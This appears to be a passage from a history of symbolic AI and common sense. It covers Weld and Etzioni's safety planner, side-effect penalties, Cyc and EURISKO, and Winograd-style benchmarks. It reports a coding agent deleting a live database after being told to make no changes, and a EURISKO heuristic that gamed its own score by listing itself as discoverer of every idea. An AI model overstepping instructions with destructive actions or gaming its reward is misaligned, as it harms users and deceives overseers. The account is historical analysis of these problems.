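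Machine learning has since met that challenge for most practical purposes. McCarthy also expected a successful rival to express common sense in a form that people can communicate, which he predicted would mean reinventing most of logic. Machine learning has not yet expressed common sense in such a form.

Birnbaum credits the logicists with making the content of knowledge a respectable subject of research, though people with no attachment to logic, including Feigenbaum, had made the same point. His main complaint is that the search for knowledge independent of any use drew logicists away from questions of content and towards the formal properties of deduction. He tells of a friend's colleague who, when asked what an introductory AI course should cover, chose Herbrand's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, as one of the most important topics. Birnbaum admits that the story isn't representative.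 The shooting problem fits his complaint rather well, because several able people spent years on it and learned more about nonmonotonic logic but nothing new about guns.

### Safety inside a symbolic planner

Weld and Etzioni (1994) applied these methods to safety in *The First Law of Robotics*, named after Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90 percent deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. They argued that people should not release autonomous agents into the real world without a credible and computationally practical way to prevent such harm. This is a claim about what should come first, but it applies only to release, so researchers could keep building planners in the meantime.

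Their planner accepts two kinds of constraint. The first, *dont-disturb*, forbids the agent from making a given condition false at any point in its plan. In the disk example, the condition is that each file either is on tape or still exists. The agent does not have to repair violations that existed when it started. This makes the constraint weaker than an ordinary rule, but it means no two such constraints can contradict each other, since an agent can always satisfy them all by changing nothing.

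Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. If deleting paper.tex would violate the condition about files, the planner has up to four options.

1. It can ignore the threat if the effect was already true at the start. Here it wasn't, because the file existed.
2. If the harmful effect occurs only under certain circumstances, it can plan to avoid those circumstances. Deletion has no such loophole.
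3. It can make the other half of the condition true, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
4. It can refuse the action and look for another plan.

The second kind of constraint, *restore*, has to hold only when the agent finishes. An agent may decompress old mail to search it, as long as it compresses the mail again afterwards. The agent follows a user's order that conflicts with *restore*, but must refuse one that conflicts with *dont-disturb*.

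Checking an action this way takes little computation. Weld and Etzioni chose constraints rather than a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, partly because a planner with such a measure might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Their planner can stop at the first plan that is safe and achieves the goal.

All of this works only if the planner has complete and correct information about the starting situation, is the only cause of change, and takes actions with predictable effects. Somebody must also list every fact that each action changes, because the planner assumes that unlisted effects don't occur. If deleting a file also breaks a colleague's program, and nobody has written that down, the planner will treat the deletion as safe.

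To solve the frame problem, the logicists wanted to assume that anything nobody had mentioned stays the same. A safety guarantee built on that assumption is only as reliable as the list of effects. Someone must also think of a harm before they can write a constraint against it. Weld and Etzioni were not sure that their two constraints were the right way to represent harm, and said the most important assumptions to weaken were complete information and an otherwise static world.

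### Side effects without a list

Side effects returned as a research topic after machine learning had displaced symbolic planning. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues made them one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In their main example, a robot rewarded for moving a box knocks over a vase on the way, because the reward does not depend on the vase. They noted the resemblance to the frame problem. A designer cannot list everything a robot should leave alone, just as a logicist could not list everything an action leaves unchanged.

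Later work therefore tried to measure disturbance in general. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) gives an agent a set of extra goals, which can be chosen at random, and estimates how well it could achieve each of them after a given action. It then makes the same estimates for doing nothing. The agent pays a penalty proportional to the differences:

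Score of action a = task reward − λ × average over extra goals of | value after a − value after doing nothing |

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Breaking the vase makes some extra goals unattainable, so the agent loses points even if nobody has mentioned vases. Weld and Etzioni's scheme compares everything with the starting situation, which gives the agent a reason to undo changes that other people make. Comparing an action with doing nothing avoids this problem. The penalty prevented many side effects in small simulated worlds, but the agent has to estimate all those values, which is much harder in an office or on the internet.

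Cases like the disk example now happen with language-model agents. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive announced a stricter separation between test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan without acting. In 2025 and 2026, developers of such agents have relied mainly on restrictions of this kind, backups, requests for human confirmation and training, none of which requires a general measure of side effects.

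Research on such measures continues on a smaller scale. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of the penalty from *Conservative Agency* and ranks it strictly above the task, much as Weld and Etzioni ranked *dont-disturb* above a user's orders. Etzioni later turned to regulation. Robohub reports that he proposed three rules, the first of which is that an AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator.

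Alignment research has inherited, almost unchanged, the question of how to achieve a goal without wrecking everything else, along with a few ideas about how to structure an answer. It has mostly dropped the logical formalism, except in proposals that again require a formal model of the world, and nobody has replaced the guarantee that the formalism provided. Weld and Etzioni's planner could not break a constraint unless its description of the world was wrong, but it had only the knowledge that people had written down for it. Replit's agent was built on a model trained on a great deal of text about databases and backups, and it had the instruction in plain English, but nothing guaranteed that it would follow the instruction.

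## Cyc and the decision to encode common sense first

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, set out to write down much the same everyday knowledge as Hayes had wanted, but for a different reason. Lenat wanted machines to learn, and two of his programs had convinced him that a machine cannot learn much unless it already knows a great deal. He worked on the project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), until his death in 2023. It was based on perhaps the clearest claim in symbolic AI about which problem to work on first.

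### Two programs that ran out of discoveries

Lenat's doctoral project, AM ("Automated Mathematician"), searched for interesting ideas in mathematics. According to Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 history of the Cyc project, Lenat gave AM 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. One heuristic was to generalise any concept with very few examples, because a looser version might be more interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each one, and worked on the highest-scoring one. It arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat had to look through its output, recognise the primes, and name them.

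After a while AM drifted back to elementary arithmetic and stopped with a warning that none of its remaining tasks had a high score. Lenat thought it had used up its heuristics. Each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so a few hundred heuristics could produce only a few hundred discoveries. AM could not invent new heuristics, and the ones Lenat added by hand kept it going only briefly.

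His next program, EURISKO, could modify its own heuristics. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a tournament of the game *Traveller*, in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. EURISKO won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons, while most entrants built around 20 large ones. Lenat claimed 60 percent of the credit, since he had gone through the program's new heuristics every morning and deleted the bad ones. One bad heuristic had earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable new idea. It raised its score without making any discoveries, which alignment researchers now call reward hacking. Lenat eventually put part of the code where the program could not change it.

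EURISKO ran out of discoveries as well. Lenat concluded that more layers of heuristics would only postpone the problem, and that people avoid it because they can draw analogies from everything else they know. For example, a doctor treating a stubborn infection might borrow the idea of containment from warfare.

The two programs provided little evidence for this guess, though it was reasonable. AM received no outside data, and EURISKO learned about fleets from the game's rules and simulated battles, so both may have lacked experience more than they lacked prior knowledge. In 1984, Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown also pointed to a different cause. AM wrote its definitions in the programming language Lisp, where a small change to a mathematical definition often produces other sensible mathematics, but a small change to a heuristic usually produced nonsense.

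### Why people had to go first

Lenat's argument for Cyc went roughly as follows.

1. Learners add to what they already know, usually by finding something similar and noting the differences. A program that knows very little will therefore learn very little.
2. A program could get the missing knowledge by reading, but it needs knowledge of the world to understand what it reads.
3. Better methods of learning or reading will not break this circle, because both need the same missing knowledge.
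4. People therefore have to write down enough knowledge by hand, after which the program can read and learn the rest.

The project's first plan, *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), already contains most of this. In *CYC* (1995), written when the team had finished about a million axioms, Lenat called the relationship between learning and prior knowledge "chicken-and-egg" and dismissed attempts to start with learning or language as "free-lunch tactics". He gave several examples of the knowledge that reading requires. To understand "the box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box", a reader needs to know roughly how big boxes, writing pens and animal pens are. Japanese has different words for hot and cold water, so a translator has to know that a kettle heats water. Researchers later made a standard test, the Winograd schemas, from examples like his one about police and demonstrators.

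Many people who disliked Cyc's methods could accept its premises. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees "wholeheartedly" that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, and treats how to encode it as a separate question.

Even if learning and understanding each need the other, it doesn't follow that common sense must be written by hand, because the two can grow together. Someone who knows half the words on a page of Spanish can often guess a few more, which makes the next page easier. Lenat's own plan relied on this kind of growth after the hand-written stage, but he thought it could start only once a large share of common sense had been encoded. In about 1990, according to Liu, his team put that share at 10 to 50 percent of all common sense, a quantity that nobody had measured.

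The claim was therefore that further progress depended in practice on encoding common sense first, although Lenat's team tended to state it more strongly. The 1985 plan says of encoding the world's knowledge that "there is no way to finesse this". But nobody in 1984 had the computing power or the digital text to train anything like a modern language model, so a critic could not have pointed to a working alternative. Lenat recalled starting with "little chance of success", and expected learning to take over from the mid-1990s.

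### The plan of 1985

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an Austin research consortium of American companies, paid for Cyc's first decade. The team planned to encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, each of a different type, and expected to encounter most of common sense in the process. A larger group of lightly trained people would then add the other 30,000 or so articles between 1988 and 1993 by copying similar entries and changing the details, such as using the entry for lions to create one for tigers. At one paragraph per person per day, the team expected this to take about 150 person-years.

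The first article was about coke, the fuel. It says that coke is hard, grey and porous, that it is left over when coal is heated without air, and that people use it to extract metals from ores. The team recorded these facts and moved each one up to the most general concept for which it held. They then wrote down what the article assumes its readers know, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that people run an industrial process only if they expect to get out something more valuable than what they put in. They were surprised by how much of this knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

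Longer articles also left facts unstated between sentences. A reader of "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. To explain why the news would have reached Wellington, the team had to add that people publicise what happens to the famous. Explaining that led them to draw a tree of basic human goals.

Lenat and colleagues also showed how such knowledge could make an expert system less brittle. Suppose a medical program has the rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has some symptom, and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. The program does not connect the words in this rule to anything else, so they might as well be meaningless labels such as F083. Cyc represents asking a question in an interview as a kind of querying, which involves communicating and remembering. Communicating requires the listener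 to understand and the speaker to want to convey the message, and remembering requires an accurate memory. By negating these requirements, Cyc can list ways the rule might fail: the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to tell the truth, or remembered wrongly. MYCIN's builders would have had to think of each exception themselves. The same general knowledge would apply when a mechanic asks a driver about a strange noise.

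### One assertion and its context

By 1995 the basic unit of Cyc was an assertion attached to a context. The builders wrote assertions in a formal language, but one of Lenat's examples amounts to this:

- Assertion: People can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts.
- Context: Everyone involved is more or less healthy and sighted, and there is enough light.
- Status: True by default.

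A context, or *microtheory*, is a set of assertions that share the same assumptions. There could be one for a child's idea of physics and another for stories in which vampires exist. A context that assumes total darkness could contain the assertion that nobody can see anything without contradicting contexts that don't assume darkness, because each holds only under its own assumptions. If Cyc uses an assertion from one context in another, it has to bring along any assumptions that the two don't share. The builders could therefore keep each context consistent without making the whole knowledge base consistent, much as Hewitt had recommended.

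Default truth allows exceptions within a context. If Cyc must work out whether a surgeon can see a patient's heart, the general assertion gives it an argument for "no", and the fact that the patient is having open-heart surgery gives it an argument for "yes". Cyc collects the arguments on both sides and compares them, and it can use other assertions to do this, such as an assertion that one is less likely than another.

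Cyc's builders started with numerical certainty factors, like those in MYCIN. But once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, they were adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would narrowly beat another. They then kept numbers only where they had statistics, and otherwise compared the arguments for and against a conclusion. This made knowledge entry more manageable, but comparing arguments is a clumsy way to combine many weak pieces of evidence. Heckerman's belief networks did that better, although they too needed somebody to supply the structure or the data.

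### What the builders had to change

In its 1985 plan, the Cyc team assumed that AI researchers had understood enough about representation and inference "for many years", but that nobody had done the work of encoding common sense. Within a few years, the team had to redesign much of Cyc's representation and inference.

Cyc originally stored knowledge in *frames*, which are records with slots for details such as the colour and ingredients of coke. Frames deal badly with a statement that relates three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or with one country's beliefs about what another country wants. The team moved to a much more expressive logical language, which required a large rewrite around 1990 that undid some of their progress. The builders also tried at first to make every assertion independent of context and put them all in one pool, and only added contexts later.

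The team had originally planned to start from encyclopedia articles, but came to think that the important knowledge was what such articles leave out because every reader already has it. In *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) described what the team had learned in five years about representation, inference and the organisation of knowledge, and gave reasons why the project might be finished in another five.

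The Cyc team was more relaxed about philosophical questions than the logicists. It wrote several small theories of time and causation that together covered the common cases, rather than looking for one correct theory of each. The team did follow McCarthy and Hayes's recommendation to separate what a system knows from how it reasons efficiently. General inference is very slow in a language that can express nearly anything, so the team gave up the guarantee that Cyc would find every valid conclusion and added special-purpose reasoning modules. Liu reports that Cyc had 20 of these modules by 1990 and eventually more than 1,000, and that the team switched off the most general one in 2010 because Cyc ran faster without it.

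The team deserves credit for the redesigns, many of which probably made Cyc better. But the redesigns were also evidence of how much work hand entry took, because people had to write more than facts.

### Forecasts and results

According to Liu, Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc's commercial launch, when Lenat considered the general knowledge base more or less done. The table compares these and earlier statements with what followed.

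| Date | Forecast or announcement | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About 30,000 articles encoded by 1993, for some 150 person-years of work | Lenat and colleagues | The team turned to knowledge that articles omit, and had about a million axioms by 1995, after some 100 person-years |
| 1990 | The project might finish in about five years | Lenat and Guha | Lenat founded a company, Cycorp, to continue it |
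| 1995 | Cyc is approaching the point where reading and learning can take over, with high hopes for the next ten years | Lenat | People were still checking each new axiom by hand in 2023 |
| 2001 | With help from volunteers online, 100 million assertions by 2007 | Liu | About 30 million by 2022 |
| 2016 | The general knowledge is largely complete, and companies can add what they need | MIT Technology Review | Cyc found some customers, but did not start learning on its own |

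The estimate of how much knowledge Cyc would need also rose. An interviewer in WIRED's *CYC-O*, which predates 1997, pointed out that it had gone from one million rules to two million and then four million. The interviewee replied that the team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are" and would have to add 20 to 40 million more things over the following decade.

The number of Cyc's assertions is a poor measure of progress. Cyc had one assertion that two professions rarely overlap unless one is a special case of the other, plus about a thousand of the form "surgeons are doctors". Together these replace roughly a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Lenat therefore called the exact count a red herring.

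The cost of adding an assertion is more informative, because the plan depended on new knowledge becoming much easier to add. By Liu's calculations, an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. This improvement took decades, and some of it may have come from copying companies' existing business rules, which is easier than working out common sense. The number of assertions doubled about every six years, and neither trend suggests that Cyc had started to teach itself.

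Some of Cyc's commercial work did benefit from its general knowledge. Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic typed requests in fairly natural English, and Cyc helped them find patients for clinical studies and showed its chain of reasoning. Lenat said this took 120,000 new assertions, but that about 95 percent of those Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already there. This is some of the best evidence in favour of Cyc, although it doesn't show whether an ordinary medical database with a good vocabulary would have done as well. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, so outsiders could hardly judge what it had achieved.

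### Does Cyc know anything?

Lenat and Feigenbaum restated the case for large knowledge bases in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* in 1991, and the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith replied in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. Smith thought they went straight from sweeping claims about intelligence to the details of data entry and skipped the hard conceptual questions in between, such as how the meaning of a statement depends on who uses it, where, and for what. He doubted that an agent's understanding could consist mainly of explicit statements detached from action. Cyc's contexts meet part of this objection, since they can represent who is speaking and when. But somebody still has to describe the situation to Cyc in its own language, and Smith's point was that people understand a great deal about their situation without describing it.

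The economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc in a 2008 blog post, "I Heart CYC", replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher who admired Lenat's program EURISKO but considered Cyc a waste of Lenat's life. Hanson pointed out that Lenat had drawn the idea for Cyc from EURISKO, and that anyone so impressed with EURISKO should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. As Hanson understood it, Lenat had concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that researchers overrate clever architecture. If so, Yudkowsky's fear that a small group would leap ahead of everyone else with a better design is unlikely to come true. Hanson accepted that people could quarrel with many of Cyc's design choices, but he expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, translating it into another form if necessary.

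Yudkowsky answered that there was hardly any knowledge in Cyc to import. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI system with a meaningless label and seeing what the system could still do. A chess program would play as well as before. He thought Cyc could still handle some simple mathematical structures but would contain no knowledge of the real world, because its apparent knowledge of the world came from the English words its builders had chosen as labels.

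Lenat and colleagues had used almost the same test against expert systems in 1985, when they rewrote the medical rule with labels like F083. They thought connecting each label to thousands of others would fix the problem, while Yudkowsky thought no number of such connections would help.

Language models suggest that Yudkowsky's criticism was too strong. A model receives words and parts of words as arbitrary numbers, and it would learn everyday knowledge just as well if someone shuffled those numbers before training. Relations between meaningless labels can therefore carry useful knowledge, if there are enough of the right kind. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about Cyc itself, whose hand-written relations never became a basis for open-ended learning. Hanson was right that knowing a lot matters, but the developers of leading language models got that knowledge from text and didn't need Cyc's.

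### What would have counted against the plan

Lenat claimed that a program cannot learn common sense on a large scale until people have written much of it down. Cyc's failure to start learning shows that the plan did not work at the scale its builders had thought sufficient. It does not refute Lenat's claim, because a defender can always say that Cyc needed more knowledge or better software for reading. Refuting the claim required a program that learned this kind of knowledge without the hand-written base.

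In 1995, the computational linguist David Yarowsky provided a partial example by training a program to tell apart two senses of a word, such as "plant" meaning a factory or vegetation. The program started with a few clue words for each sense, found passages where the word appeared with them, learned more clues from the surrounding text, and repeated the process. It chose the right sense about 96 percent of the time. A few months later, Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve ambiguities like the one about the pen.

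Lenat was right about his carefully chosen sentences. "The box is in the pen" offers few clues of the kind that Yarowsky's program used, and deciding between two senses of a word is a long way from common sense. But the program did improve on its own from a very small start, which according to Lenat's argument should have been nearly impossible. That was a reason to ask how much of the problem the same method could solve with more text. It might have justified spending some of the money on finding out, though not abandoning Cyc in 1995.

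The team could also have tested its plan much earlier. In 1985 each new article needed dozens of new common-sense concepts. Lenat and colleagues predicted that this would fall to about one new concept for every ten articles after the first few thousand, a forecast they could have checked. They could also have given the same reading program a tenth of the knowledge base, then half, then all of it, and measured how much it learned from new text without help. If learning accelerates once the knowledge base is large, the results should have improved steeply as it grew. A lack of improvement by 1990 would have been a serious warning.

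To its credit, the 1985 plan said what the team would do if it could not reach each goal, but most of the answers were ways to continue. If the number of new concepts per article did not fall, the team would need better tools and perhaps a different way of organising the knowledge. If they were not going to get close to finishing the encyclopedia, they might hire more people. If connecting Cyc to other AI programs did not improve those programs, they might have to wait until Cyc was nearly full size. This last goal came closest to testing whether the knowledge was worth having, and the plan let the team put off judging that until almost all the money was spent. The team would rethink the entire project only if they could not encode an example of every type of article after a few years' work, which tested whether people could write the knowledge down but not whether they needed to.

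When the team found problems with its methods, it changed them. It replaced the representation language, the certainty factors and the encyclopedia plan, all of which took considerable work. But it never considered that it might be wrong about the need for hand-written knowledge. Liu finds that Lenat used much the same arguments against neural networks in the 2010s as he had used against other methods in the 1980s. If every learning program without a large knowledge base is bound to stop improving, then the early successes of such programs are no reason to change course.

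Funding made it easier to continue. The consortium supported Cyc for ten years without much pressure to sell anything, and Cycorp later relied on government contracts and specialised commercial systems. These could satisfy customers whether or not Cyc ever learned to read, so the company's income showed little about whether its main hypothesis was right. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the funding pushed the project in the direction it needed to go. There were also few outside tests, since Cycorp published little and avoided public benchmarks. Some anonymous former employees have claimed on a web forum that programmers wrote special code to make demonstrations work, and that Lenat then mistook the results for general reasoning. Liu calls these stories unverified, so they are weak evidence, but the lack of outside tests would have made such a misunderstanding hard to correct.

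### After language models

Shortly before he died, Lenat wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) with Gary Marcus. They argued that language models reason unreliably and cannot properly explain their answers, and proposed using a system like Cyc to check the models' output. In mathematics, Lean similarly checks the proofs that AlphaProof finds. Common sense is harder to check. Lean needs exact definitions and rules of proof, whereas Cyc can check a claim about a wedding or a camping trip only if its assertions cover the situation and the claim has been translated correctly into its formal language.

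Lenat and Marcus thought language models could do some of this translating, since they were often better than Cyc at understanding English. They also suggested using the models to propose new assertions for Cyc. Lenat had once planned to write the knowledge by hand so that machines could learn to read, but he now hoped that language models, which had learned to read without that knowledge, would help write the rest of it.

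In *A Community-Driven Vision for a New Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), Vinay Chaudhri and colleagues report on a workshop where more than 50 researchers discussed a successor to projects like Cyc. They still consider the lack of a general, verifiable and widely available source of knowledge a serious gap, partly because of language models' errors. Their proposal is more modular than Cyc and much more open, with shared conventions for contributors and knowledge modules that people can try out in practical applications. They want it to make existing AI systems more reliable, and those systems can learn before it is finished.

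## How language models passed tests of common sense

Researchers have tested both hand-encoded knowledge and learned models on pronoun puzzles and science exams. The results nearly settle whether Lenat was right that people had to write down common sense before machines could learn much.

### From Winograd's sentence to a test

In 1995, Lenat and colleagues defended Cyc with sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the police, but would take it to mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". Lenat did not think word statistics could settle this. He wrote that the task goes "from impossible to trivial" for anyone who already knows a few things about police and demonstrators.

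His example closely follows one about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit, in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines on many such sentences. He wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation and can do well by joking and evading questions.

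In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern give the example of a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. The program has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Each puzzle has a twin in which changing a word or two, here "big" to "small", reverses the answer. The examiner picks one twin at random. A crude trick, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gets one twin right and the other wrong, so on average it does no better than chance.

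The designers also tried to exclude sentences that could be solved by word association. In one example, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. This is too easy because texts often mention racecars and speed together, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted the puzzles to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably solve them.

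Levesque and colleagues considered it "wildly implausible" that the statistics of "feared" and "advocated" could produce the right answers to Winograd's puzzle. They thought explicitly represented knowledge was most likely to succeed, but wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it". The challenge is a fairly good test of Lenat's claim because people who shared much of his outlook designed it to defeat the methods he had dismissed.

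### From chance to 90 percent

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held as a contest only once, in 2016, with a prize of $25,000. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* reports on six programs from four entrants. Good schemas are hard to write (Davis, one of the paper's authors, managed about three an hour), so the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from published texts. The best program scored 58 percent, after a correction for a punctuation problem in the input files, while people scored above 90 percent. The second round would have used actual schemas, but the organisers never held it because no program qualified.

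According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), most of the other entrants hand-encoded only the knowledge that the published examples required, and their programs did no better than chance on new problems. The paper also describes a later reasoning program that solved 84 percent of a standard set of schema sentences when people translated the sentences into its formal language and supplied the background knowledge. The reasoning program solved fewer than half when another program did the translating. The reasoning worked tolerably well, but getting the right material into the program was again the obstacle.

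Language models need no such translation. One common method replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compares the probability the model gives to the words that follow. For Lenat's sentence, this means comparing the probability of "feared violence" after "because the police" with its probability after "because the demonstrators". The table shows how several programs did on the standard set of 273 schema sentences.

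| Date | Program | Help with this kind of task | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2018 | Rule-based program | Rules and a search for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Early language model | None | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Further training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Further training on the WinoGrande puzzles | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

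People scored 92 percent in a study that used about half of these sentences. RoBERTa, a version of Google's BERT model trained on much more text, came closest to that score, but it had also been trained on tens of thousands of similar puzzles. GPT-3 scored slightly lower without that extra training, so its result is better evidence against Lenat.

### Leaks, cues and harder puzzles

Two of the challenge's creators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, were among those who declared it defeated. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to treat common sense as a prerequisite for working out what a pronoun refers to, and saw little evidence that the models of 2022 could reason with it consistently. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract "clever tricks" for one narrow task and leave the problem of understanding untouched.

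Some of the sentences did contain cues. In one, a man has sold his house and bought a new one, and will be moving out of "it" soon. The phrase "moving out of his old house" is far more common than the same phrase with "new", so a program can answer without following the story. An earlier study found 37 sentences like this among the 273. A program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would average about 57 percent, so cues this obvious cannot explain scores near 90 percent, though subtler ones might explain more.

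In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the subtler cues. They paid online workers to write new puzzles and had other workers check them, which left about 53,000. They then used RoBERTa to turn most of these puzzles into lists of numbers and trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of the lists. If the classifiers usually got a puzzle right, it probably contained a pattern that gave the answer away, so the researchers discarded it. They repeated this until few such puzzles remained. One discarded puzzle concerned a climber who stuck to beginners' walls because he was weak. A program can solve it without knowing anything about climbing, by matching the unflattering word "weak" to the unflattering half of the sentence.

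About 12,000 puzzles remained in the new set, WinoGrande. People got 94 percent of them right. The best model got 79 percent, down from 90 percent on the original set, which suggests that cues had inflated its earlier score. But models improved quickly, and by 2021 a fine-tuned one had reached 91 percent. Kocijan and colleagues did not find this very impressive either, because many of the new puzzles were flawed. In one, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the solver must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square", though the sentence already gives the answer.

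Models may also have seen the puzzles, and their answers, during training. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that RedPajama, a large collection of training text, contains 58 percent of the original Winograd schemas. WinoGrande is better protected because its creators never published the test answers, and Gevers and colleagues found that memorisation had little effect on models' scores there.

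They did find that wording mattered. When they rephrased WinoGrande puzzles so that the missing word came at the end, every model they tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78 to 70 percent, and the largest OPT model from 69 to 58, where guessing would give 50. A paraphrase shouldn't confuse someone who understands a situation, so this is evidence that the models understood these situations less well than their original scores implied.

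The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the researchers also had to change the scoring method, from the probability of the words after the blank to the probability of the words in it. Some of the paraphrases were also poor. In a sample of 100, all three annotators accepted 85. The mistakes were spread across subjects, with the largest Llama 2 model scoring between 68 and 74 percent on rephrased physical, social, numerical, spatial and temporal puzzles. The results show that high scores can hide common-sense errors, but the models tested date from 2022 to 2024, so the results don't show how often the leading models of 2026 make such errors.

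### Seventy pages of chemistry

Science exams show more directly how much work hand-encoding takes. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences and explain its answers. In 2002 it started a six-month pilot called Project Halo. Three teams, led by the research institute SRI International, Cycorp and the German company Ontoprise, had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The pages covered part of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, an American exam that can earn school students university credit.

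Vulcan then locked the systems away and released 100 new questions. The teams had two weeks to translate these into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations added no information. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations separately, giving each equal weight.

All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of the professors' marks for correctness were above 40 percent, which is roughly a 3 on the exam's five-point scale. The average student gets 2.82. On the multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise scored about 70 percent and Cycorp slightly above 50. Cycorp lost some of these marks because its system sometimes gave more than one answer.

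Each team's work cost around $10,000 a page, or about $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that rate, the same work on a 1,000-page textbook would cost about $10 million, and someone would still have to translate every question.

The pilot also tested whether Cyc's general knowledge helped with a new subject. Partly for this purpose, Vulcan included a section of questions that called for some common sense. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others, and Ontoprise had started from nothing. SRI did best on the section, and the organisers were surprised that Cycorp did not do better. They found no measurable advantage from Cyc's extra knowledge anywhere in the exam. Lenat had expected a large stock of common sense to make new knowledge easier to add. That apparently did not happen here, though four months may have been too short for Cycorp's engineers to connect chemistry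 to the rest of Cyc.

### Aristo's science exams

Allen later founded the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which began a project called Aristo in 2014 with much the same long-term goal. Aristo took New York State's Regents science exams for school pupils, with the questions exactly as printed. One question for eighth-graders (about age 13) is about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. To work out that they move faster, a pupil needs to know that heat speeds particles up and that melting something involves heating it.

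*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best system in 2016 scored 59.3 percent on an eighth-grade exam. At that time Aristo, the system the paper describes, relied mostly on searching text, word statistics, and reasoning with automatically extracted facts and rules. By 2019 it scored 91.6 percent, and more than 83 percent on the exam for the final year of school.

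Most of this improvement came from language models, though Aristo's older components still contributed. For each possible answer, Aristo searched a collection of text for relevant sentences and gave them to a model such as RoBERTa, along with the question and the answer. The model, which the researchers had trained further on reading tests and science questions, scored each answer, and Aristo ranked the answers by score.

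Clark and colleagues checked whether Aristo relied on shortcuts. A version that saw only the answer choices, without the questions, got 38 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When they added four wrong answers chosen to fool Aristo, its scores fell by about 10 percent. These checks make it unlikely that giveaways in the answers explain most of its success.

The scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. They can't be compared directly with Project Halo's scores, because Halo's questions were at university level and many required written answers. But Aristo read the questions itself, and nobody had to encode a textbook for it first.

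### Did common sense have to come first?

GPT-3 learned English, and learned to solve most of Levesque's puzzles, without anyone first giving it a knowledge base. Whether or not the puzzles measure common sense, this refutes the claim that people must encode common sense before a machine can learn language. If the puzzles do measure it, GPT-3 learned a good deal of it from text. If they don't, as Kocijan and colleagues came to believe, a program can work out who "they" refers to without common sense, so Lenat's example gives no reason to encode it first. GPT-3 also got 78 percent on WinoGrande, where memorisation is a much weaker explanation than it is for Levesque's puzzles.

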